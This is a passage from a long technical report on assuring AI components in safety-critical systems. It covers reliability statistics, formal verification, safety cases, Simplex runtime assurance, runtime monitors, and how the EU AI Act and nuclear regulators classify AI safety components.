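An assessor who starts at 94 per cent instead of 75 per cent needs over 1,800 fewer tests without having learned anything new about the component. The starting figure therefore needs its own evidence, some of which can come from the developer's record. Under a rule that Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993, an assessor who begins with no opinion and sees that all ten of a developer's earlier products succeeded should give the next one a 92 per cent chance of success. The rule applies only if the new product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. Adelard's report notes that AI development methods vary widely and that good practice can quickly become outdated, which makes resemblance even harder to measure for AI.

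Even a prior that seems neutral can be optimistic about reliability. Littlewood and Wright's figure of 4,602 demands came from treating every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of PFD, and made the least favourable assumption within each range. The same claim then needed 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

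After a failure, justifiable confidence in a component also depends on how detailed the records are. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad compares assessors who know whether a failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm with assessors who know only that something failed. In one comparison, the better-informed assessor's justifiable confidence fell to zero after a single failure, and no number of later successes could restore it. The other assessor, with the same prior beliefs, could regain confidence after a finite number of successes. The better-informed assessor could do so only with evidence for a minimum rate of each type of failure. A log of an AI safety component should therefore record missed demands and false activations separately from the beginning.

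### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range, including inputs that nobody has tested. A well-known early example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the very large table that supplied the system's advice. Each network has 300 artificial neurons and takes in five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft.

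In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that could prove properties of these networks. For example, it could check whether a network would ever give a certain kind of advice when the other aircraft was within a specified range of positions and speeds. It proved several properties and found inputs that violated others. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests of the same property.

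The method worked because engineers could express the requirements as distances, angles and speeds. They could also write numerical requirements for a small model that reads a few plant instruments, such as "always demand a shutdown above 93 bar", but not for a camera system that has to recognise people. Later tools can analyse much larger image networks, but they mostly prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the model's answer. Such a proof can hold even when the model has missed a person in that image.

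Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems in applying formal verification directly to large models, because the models are large and their tasks are hard to specify. They recommend proving properties of smaller parts of the system and of the connections between them. They also stress that a proof about a model is useful only if it relates to what the whole system must do. A network proven to demand a shutdown when its pressure reading exceeds 93 bar will not demand one if the transmitter is stuck at 80 bar, even if the real pressure is above 93 bar.

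### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that a particular version of an obstacle detector will miss fewer than one demand in 100 at a particular level crossing. The developer breaks this into smaller claims about the camera, the model's performance in each kind of weather, how often those conditions occur and how updates are controlled. The developer then supports each smaller claim with test results, proofs, maintenance records or expert judgement.

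This structure shows where the argument depends on an assumption. Suppose the tests give 95 per cent confidence in the PFD, but the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the tests represent conditions at the crossing. If unrepresentative tests provide no evidence, the overall confidence is about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86 per cent. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above 90 per cent, so the developer would gain more by studying conditions at the crossing.

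Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Compliance with a standard is also weak evidence for a particular probability of failure on demand (PFD). In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini criticised the users of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, for having no agreed view of how reliable a system will be if its developers follow the practices recommended for each safety integrity level (SIL).

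Critics also argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because a team that has to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

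Assurance 2.0, one of several newer approaches, requires a safety case to deal explicitly with "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. For an obstacle detector, these could include test images taken from the same videos as the training images, mislabelled obstacles, or earlier versions that failed the test and do not appear in the report. An assessor can investigate each of these directly, but needs the original data and the full test history from the developer.

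## Can a simpler system guard against the AI's errors?

Engineers use tests, proofs and safety cases to try to show that an AI component is reliable enough. They can also make the overall system depend less on the AI by adding a simpler system that takes over before the AI's errors cause harm. They call this approach runtime assurance, and its best-known design is Simplex.

### How Simplex works

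A Simplex system has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be an AI model, normally runs the process. A simple controller can do much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the process safe. A switch monitors the process and transfers control to the simple controller when necessary.

The difficulty is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. Engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller is guaranteed to restore safety. Yang, Islam and colleagues describe this as a key step in setting the switching condition in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The switch must happen while the process is still inside the region, because outside it the simple controller may be unable to reach a safe state.

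Suppose an AI model controls the inlet of the pressure vessel from the first section. The simple controller can only close a second inlet valve, which takes five seconds, and the pressure can rise by at most 1 bar a second. To keep the pressure below 98 bar, where the relief valve opens, the simple controller must start closing the valve before the pressure reaches 93 bar. If the switch checks the pressure once a second, it must transfer control at 92 bar, because the pressure could rise by another bar before the next check.

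This calculation uses no information about the AI model, so the pressure would stay below 98 bar even if a bad update made the model much worse. But the calculation depends on the maximum rate of rise. If the model could open another inlet and double that rate, the pressure could reach almost 104 bar before the valve closed, and only the relief valve could keep it below the vessel's limit of 100 bar.

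Simplex works without anyone knowing whether the AI's commands are correct. Sha explains this in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* by comparison with sorting a list. A fast, unverified program can sort the list, because a short program can check the result and a slow, verified program can redo the work if the check fails. A command to a plant or aircraft may be impossible to check for correctness, so the switch checks only whether the system would remain recoverable after the command. It rejects commands that might make the system unrecoverable and accepts the rest.

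Zheng and colleagues describe a variant of the switch, called shielding, that leaves the AI in control and blocks or changes only its unsafe commands.

### Where Simplex came from

Simplex was first developed in the 1990s to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process. The last attempt to change its control code had stopped production completely, and the line manager did not want to risk it again.

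When a system ran several computers and followed the majority, upgrading a minority of them had no effect, but a bug in an upgrade to the majority could bring down the system. Simplex let new software take control while trusted software remained ready to take over. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control program, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

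In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to an industrial process that deposits thin films from a vapour. Sha also gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. To benefit from this, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle, even when the normal controller is flying.

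### What the simple system costs

A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. Suppose its AI detects obstacles at 100 metres, but its simple checker detects them only at 40 metres. If the AI misses a stationary obstacle, the checker brakes too late and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The checker can guarantee a stop within 40 metres only if the vehicle travels at no more than about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). The AI's longer range does not raise this limit, because the guarantee has to hold when the AI fails.

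Vehicles that brake slowly would have to keep to a lower speed. With the same delay and 40-metre checker range, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² could travel at only about 8.5 m/s (30 km/h).

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a checker of this kind for cars. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric rule that separates obstacles from the ground by the angles between neighbouring points. The checker determines how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, without classifying it. It therefore cannot make the error that Uber's system made in Tempe, where changes in the pedestrian's classification disrupted the prediction of her path.

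Because the rule is simple, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be to guarantee that the checker detects it at a given distance. They also tested the rule on recorded data from 16 clear-weather driving scenes. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the checker had missed none. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in the other ten the checker had split one vehicle into two. However, many labels marked the same objects in successive frames, so the test contained far fewer than 7,565 independent demands.

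In the simulation, the lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the safety guarantee held only up to 17.71 m/s. With the simulated car's strong brakes and very short delay, that speed corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the checker often detected the obstacle from further away. At or below 17.71 m/s, a car whose AI had missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person walking into the car's path.

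Fog reduces the guaranteed speed much further. By the paper's rule of thumb, a lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. If a 100-metre lidar can detect obstacles at only 10 metres, the vehicle in the first example must slow to 28 km/h, and at 1 metre, to walking pace. An operator who ignores this limit loses the guarantee in weather where the AI may also be less reliable.

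The switch can take little computing time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to protect a mobile robot whose AI controller had learned by imitation (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). The switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available for each control step. The AI's freedom to act depended mainly on the size of the region the researchers could certify as safe for the simple controller.

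### Letting the checker use the AI's outputs

A checker that brakes for every nearby object may make a vehicle almost unusable. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reduced unnecessary braking by letting the checker use some of the AI's outputs. Safety standards normally prohibit this, because an error by the AI could then disable the check on it.

Under their condition, the checker may use an AI output only if the function that produces it neither feeds data into the function being checked nor depends on that function's results. For example, a checker that guards against missed obstacles can use the AI's lane detection, but not an image-processing step that the AI's obstacle detector also relies on, because one error there could affect both the detector and the checker. It also cannot use outputs calculated from the detector's results, because that would create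 a loop that the researchers' analysis does not cover.

With lane information, the checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. The researchers proved that this preserves the original guarantee when obstacle detection is the only function that fails. If lane detection fails as well, neither version guarantees safety, and the version with lane information is riskier than the original, though no riskier than having no checker.

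Suppose, using invented figures, that a lane error causes a crash 10 per cent of the time, an unchecked missed obstacle causes one 50 per cent of the time, and a lane error makes the new checker fail half the time. When the AI makes both errors, the chance of a crash is 10 per cent with the original checker, 32.5 per cent with the new one and 55 per cent with none.

The proof does not show how often both errors occur together. In the tests, one AI model produced the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or fog could degrade both, even though neither is calculated from the other. The researchers also assumed that all sensors worked, that obstacles stood still and that lane detection was correct in the test scenarios.

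The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands that the AI had given on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the AI alone crashed in all ten runs, while the car stopped safely in all ten with either the original checker or the one that used lane information. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no car hit it, but the car finished the route in one run out of ten with the original checker and in seven with the one that used lane information. The difference suggests a real improvement, but ten runs are too few to measure its size.

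The checker can also send the AI information about an obstacle so that it can plan a new route, and brake only if the new plan is unsafe too. The driving model in the main tests could not accept this information, so the researchers tested the approach in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### Monitoring the AI itself

Simplex checks the state of the process or vehicle. A runtime monitor can instead check the AI's inputs and outputs for signs that it is likely to be wrong. There are four common kinds of check:

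- **Unfamiliar input.** The monitor can check whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, or compare properties such as an image's brightness with the training data.
- **Low confidence.** The monitor rejects answers with a low confidence score, or answers on which several models disagree. It can also look for unusual values inside the model.
- **Disagreement between sensors.** If the camera model reports a clear track but the radar detects an object 80 metres ahead, the monitor can slow the train.
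- **Broken physical rules.** A person a few metres away cannot vanish between two images, and the pressure in a sealed vessel cannot halve in a hundredth of a second.

These checks are indirect because the monitor usually does not know the right answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies and other publications by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers track changes in its inputs or predictions instead of measuring its accuracy. Such a monitor can raise a false alarm over an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly, or miss an error on a familiar one.

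### A test of monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of three monitors on a model that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the model on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, did not locate it accurately enough or reported a runway that was not there. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

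One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range expected for a landing. Another compared four properties of the image, including brightness and colour saturation, with those of the training images. The last looked for unusual values inside the model. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the final column is calculated from the study's results.

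| Monitor | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and angles | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected many correct answers. The AI's answers on the images they accepted were only slightly more reliable than its answers on the full set. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left errors on 12.0 per cent of all images, compared with 10.5 per cent for the monitors.

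This comparison is partly unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the operating conditions even when the model happens to be right. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, so better ones may exist. They concluded that their monitors rejected too much for use in safety-critical systems.

They then degraded the images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, at three strengths each. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The image-property monitor rejected all of these images, but the monitor of values inside the model let through errors on 76.9 per cent. With a medium "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the two monitors together let through errors on 27.5 per cent.

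A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the AI, especially if it relies on the AI's internal values. Like any detector, it can also raise so many false alarms that operators ignore it.

### When there is no simple check or safe fallback

Rejecting an answer is useful only if the system can do something safe without it. A car may be able to brake, while an aircraft may have to abandon the landing and climb away. Stopping is not always safe, as in the case of the burning train in a tunnel. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots and vehicles, adds the case of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. The fallback must also work without whatever has failed, such as a camera blinded by fog.

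Some hazards are also hard to detect without AI. Checking a pressure limit takes only a gauge, but Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. Other conditions cannot be checked in time. Zheng and colleagues point out that some safety properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to calculate while the system is running.

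Designers can sometimes simplify the task until a conventional device can do it. A robot cell doesn't have to recognise people if a light curtain stops the robot whenever anything crosses the entrance, although a pallet will then stop it too. This does not work where objects have to pass through, or where conventional sensors cannot detect the hazard, as with the gas leak that the wind carried away from every fixed detector. The designer then has to remove the hazard, restrict the operation, or rely on the AI and prove that it is reliable enough.

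### AI outside or inside the safety function

The evidence required depends on whether the AI is part of the safety function. It is if the system relies on the AI to detect the hazard, even when a monitor checks the AI's outputs, but not if a simple safeguard performs the whole function.

| What to establish | AI outside the safety function | AI inside the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's behaviour | How often it creates demands | Its PFD in the stated operating conditions |
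| The other parts | The simple safeguard's PFD, and that it acts early enough | The PFD of sensors and actuators, and how many of the AI's misses the monitor catches |
| Independence | The AI cannot disable or delay the safeguard | The monitor does not fail on the same cases as the AI |
| After retraining | The demand rate and the most severe demand have not increased | The PFD and the monitor's performance are still acceptable |

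If the AI is outside the safety system, the accident rate still depends on how often the AI creates demands on that system, but a demand rate is much easier to measure than a low probability of failure on demand (PFD). Three years without a demand give about 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one a year, provided conditions stay the same. Showing by testing that a PFD is below 0.001, at the same confidence, takes 2,995 demands without a failure.

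The simple safeguard also has to be independent of the AI in practice. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a Simplex layout alone does not establish this. The safety case must examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and timing. For example, an AI program that uses too much of a shared processor could delay the switch to the safeguard until recovery is impossible. The system in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses this by running the AI and the safety software in separate sections of one computer, with reserved memory capacity and limits on delay.

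When the AI is part of the safety function, adding a monitor may not reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model misses 2 per cent of people and the function needs a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. The monitor must then catch at least 95 per cent of the misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the developer must test the monitor on 59 misses, and it must catch them all. At a miss rate of 2 per cent, collecting 59 misses takes about 2,950 demands, almost as many as testing the whole function directly. The developer can reduce the number of tests only by finding the model's misses more efficiently, for example by staging difficult cases. The developer then has to show that the monitor catches the same share of misses in real use.

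Regulators in several sectors prefer safeguards without AI, as later sections describe. A developer can still add an AI detector that only triggers extra stops. The developer can then base the reliability claim on the conventional safeguard alone, provided that safeguard covers the hazard. Any further hazards the AI catches are a benefit not included in the claim.

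## Which AI systems does EU law count as safety components?

Engineers count an AI system as part of the safety function if the plant relies on it to detect the hazard. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is a safety component depends on what the supplier intends it to do and on what its failure would endanger. A safety component can fall into the "high-risk" category, to which most of the Act's duties apply.

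The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act in July 2026. Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a safety component is "a component of a product or of an AI system" that "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system" or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The amendment clarified that a component fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to the health and safety of people or to property.

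A camera system meets the first test if its supplier sells it to stop a robot when someone enters the cell, regardless of how well it works. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a disclaimer is not enough to avoid high-risk status if the provider's marketing encourages a high-risk use.

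The second test is whether a system's failure would cause danger, regardless of the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts missed hazards, false alarms, drift and late responses among the relevant failures, but the danger must be more than theoretical. The test can therefore cover a product that its supplier calls an efficiency tool, much as HSE's instruction to inspectors does in Britain.

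The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, and the first two affect what counts as a safety component. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses the exclusion if a system's failure would endanger health and safety but, unlike the definition in Article 3(14), does not mention property. An AI optimiser that could wreck an unattended turbine without putting anyone at risk might therefore meet the definition's second test and still be excluded. A court would have to decide whether the legislators intended that.

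### Two routes to high-risk status

A safety component counts as high-risk only through one of two routes. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are either products or safety components of products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before it goes on sale. Under a new Article 6(1c), an assessment does not count if the law requires it only for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference.

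Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's draft still treats AI safety components in such products as high-risk. Manufacturers may keep assessing these products themselves only if they also apply harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then. It covers quality management, so manufacturers cannot yet meet this condition with standards alone.

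The infrastructure route, in Article 6(2) and Annex III, covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Legislators included these components because a failure could endanger many lives and seriously disrupt society and the economy (*Recital 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Chemical plants are not on the list, so an AI system that shuts down a chemical reactor can be high-risk only through the product route, for example as part of the pressure equipment.

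### The duties and when they start

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They also need a quality management system and a conformity assessment. After the sale, they must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must use it correctly, ensure human oversight and monitor it, as the industry association AIOTI summarises in its *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025). The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD).

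These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the infrastructure route and from 2 August 2028 to those on the product route. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators postponed them mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells the first unit of a substation monitor in November 2027 can go on selling identical units to private operators for years without meeting the new duties. A significant redesign ends the exemption even if it corrects a weakness. The recital on this rule does not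 specify whether retraining a model counts as a design change, although retraining can alter the model's behaviour on any input.

### Machinery, aircraft, trains and road vehicles

The AI Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, but for products in Section B the legislators left the details to each sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B because manufacturers would otherwise have had to apply both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which partly overlap.

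| What the AI system is part of | Source of the AI duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, heating or water supply, road traffic, critical digital infrastructure | AI Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres | AI Act | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | New requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
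| Aircraft, trains, road vehicles | Each sector's own rules | No common date |

A camera that stops a robot can still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) continues to apply to machinery. But the AI requirements for its manufacturer will be in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators. These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and must provide a consistent level of protection. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

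The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which contains most of the deployers' duties. A factory that uses an AI people detector still has to follow workplace safety law, but it may have no AI-specific duty to monitor the detector in use. That could be a gap, since drift and staff reliance develop after installation.

The obligation is looser in transport. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules, it must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account, and the Omnibus extended this to more parts of aviation law. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* creates the same duty for vehicle rules, and the Act amends railway interoperability law in a similar way. Unlike the machinery provisions, these clauses set no deadline for new AI requirements.

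### The Commission's examples for products

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. By early December it did not appear to have done so. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The draft quotes the definition as it stood before the July amendment, but its product examples probably still hold because the amendment closely matches the draft's reading of "safety function".

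An AI system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown clearly meets the first test, because its purpose is to prevent an explosion. If it is part of equipment for explosive atmospheres that requires third-party assessment, it is high-risk and the AI Act's duties apply directly from August 2028.

A combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance is harder to classify because its purpose is to save fuel, not to ensure safety. The European Commission would count it as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The Commission would not count a program that only schedules heating around a family's habits, because its failure would lead to discomfort or a higher bill.

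The same optimiser could therefore count as a safety component in one boiler and not in another. Suppose one boiler lets the optimiser set the mixture of gas and air freely, while another has an independent device that cuts off the gas before the mixture becomes dangerous. The provider can argue that the optimiser cannot endanger anyone in the second boiler. That possibility gives designers a good reason to add a simple safeguard, but the argument is incomplete if the device has to step in often. If it is needed ten times a year and fails one time in 1,000, each boiler will have a dangerous mixture once every 100 years on average. Across 100,000 boilers, that is 1,000 dangerous mixtures a year.

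### The Commission's examples for infrastructure

For infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add the stricter condition that the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. Systems that only support, inform or optimise do not qualify.

An AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre meets this condition. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an online list of examples, cites its role in preventing damage to the building and harm to people. For the same reason, the controller does not qualify for the exceptions in Article 6(3), which cover some Annex III systems that perform minor tasks, such as preparing material for an assessment.

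A model that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not a safety component, because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. Robots that patrol heating plants are not safety components either if they can only detect problems. In the Commission's view, they have no safety function because they cannot intervene or avert a danger.

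These two exclusions are hard to reconcile with the draft itself, which lists detecting dangerous situations and detecting maintenance needs as safety functions. The online list also gives some similar systems opposite classifications.

| Task | Counts as a safety component | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a danger | Recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Patrolling a heating plant to detect problems |
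| Finding anomalies in power grid data | Supporting decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Flagging anomalies for an operator to check |
| Predicting trouble | Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Predicting pipeline maintenance |

### Problems with the line

The Commission excludes the patrol robots because they cannot act, but a system that only detects can still be essential to safety. Suppose workers on inspection rounds find nine in ten leaks at a heating plant. If the plant replaces the rounds with a robot that finds seven in ten, three times as many leaks go unnoticed. The Commission accepts this reasoning for bridges. It counts the system that recognises heavy objects as a safety component because a failure could mean that nobody detects a collapse in time.

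The presence of other safeguards is another weak reason for excluding a system. The Commission gives this reason for excluding the pipeline model and a road maintenance predictor, yet it includes the bridge system, which it describes as an additional component comparable to an emergency button. Every layer of protection is additional to the others, so this reason could exclude almost any of them.

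Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. But the Commission excludes one of its examples, a grid anomaly detector, partly because a human checks its output. The experiments described earlier showed that operators often miss what an automated system misses, so a human check is not necessarily a second safeguard.

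In another example, an AI system warns a grid control centre of impending outages. The Commission does not count it as a safety component, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reason overlooks outages that the system fails to predict, which may be the greater danger if operators have come to rely on its warnings.

The draft also leaves little room for the second test in infrastructure, where it would count an AI system as a safety component "only if" the system performs a listed safety function. It excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances on the grounds that it has no direct link to potential harm, though the draft acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Article 6(1b), adopted after the draft, makes no exception for infrastructure. If the model's failure would endanger health and safety, the amended Act appears to count it as a safety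 component even if its purpose is only to support planning. The final guidelines will have to address this conflict.

A system's intended purpose is also a poor guide to how much safety depends on it. The plant tested its shutdown valve less often because a model was monitoring it. A pipeline operator may likewise halve its inspections, which makes safety depend more on the model even though the model's stated purpose stays the same.

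The Act deals with part of this problem. An operator that gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. This would probably apply if an engineer connected a factory's advisory camera to a circuit that stops dangerous equipment. Cutting inspections is much less clearly a change in the system's purpose. Even when the operator becomes the provider, the original supplier has no duty to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

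### The same system at two operators

The infrastructure route also depends on who operates the system. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines place a system in Annex III by this route only if a member state has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Under the directive, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Identification of critical entities*, a critical entity must provide an essential service, and an incident must be capable of significantly disrupting such services. These criteria measure how much society depends on the operator, not how dangerous its plant is. Suppose two district heating companies use the same AI system to shut down identical boilers. One serves 300,000 homes and has critical status, while the other serves 3,000 and does not.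 A boiler explosion could kill the same number of workers at either plant, but only the first company's AI system would be high-risk by this route. The second company's system might still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Agence Europe reported in *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* that most governments had not implemented the 2022 directive as of September 2025. Such delays could leave similar operators with different status in different countries.

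An operator does not have to tell suppliers that it is a critical entity, so a supplier may not know whether the duties for high-risk AI apply to a particular sale. McCann FitzGerald notes that an operator can require compliance with those duties in its purchasing documents without revealing its status. Operators that are not critical entities could do the same.

### The case for a narrow scope and the case against it

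Law firms disagree about how broad the draft guidelines are. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) calls their interpretation of "safety component" expansive for products, while William Fry says the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly. Both views have some support, because the product guidelines apply two alternative tests and the infrastructure guidelines require direct protection.

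The legislators narrowed the definition in July because they feared it would class systems as high-risk when the risk did not justify it. Documentation and assessment cost money, and a smart thermostat that can cause only discomfort does not need them. Too broad a scope could also leave plants less safe. Suppose a plant's existing alarms miss 10 per cent of leaks, and an extra AI detector would find half of those. If the owner decides not to buy it because of compliance costs, the plant continues to miss 10 per cent of leaks instead of 5 per cent. Systems outside the high-risk category are still subject to ordinary product and workplace safety law.

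That argument works only while the AI supplements the existing safeguards. Once the owner removes an alarm or an inspection round because of the AI, the comparison with the old plant no longer applies, and leak detection depends on a system that may never have undergone a high-risk assessment. A rule based on whether the AI can act does not account for this change. It would be more accurate to ask what else would catch the hazard if the AI missed it, and to ask again whenever the other safeguards change.

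Some proposals would widen the infrastructure category to include systems that are integral to reliability and continuity. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission listed these proposals as an issue to monitor in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), but considered amendments premature. Such a change might bring in the model that forecasts grid imbalances, but not necessarily the patrol robot, because a leak can injure a worker without interrupting the heating supply.

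## How do regulators of nuclear sites, power grids and process plants treat AI?

The AI Act determines which duties apply to an AI system, but not how much an operator may rely on that system when estimating the risk of an accident. Safety regulators and the committees that write engineering standards decide that for nuclear sites and process plants. For power grids, some of the most specific advice on AI comes from cyber security agencies.

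### What AI does at these sites now

AI has little control over the operation of nuclear plants. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, found only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear installations in any country, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The agendas on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* give a similar impression. Companies have presented tools that search documents, plan how to arrange fuel in a reactor core and help with visual inspections. None of the talk titles describes a commercial reactor that relies on AI to shut down, although the agendas are not a survey of AI use.

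| Sector | Task | AI's authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
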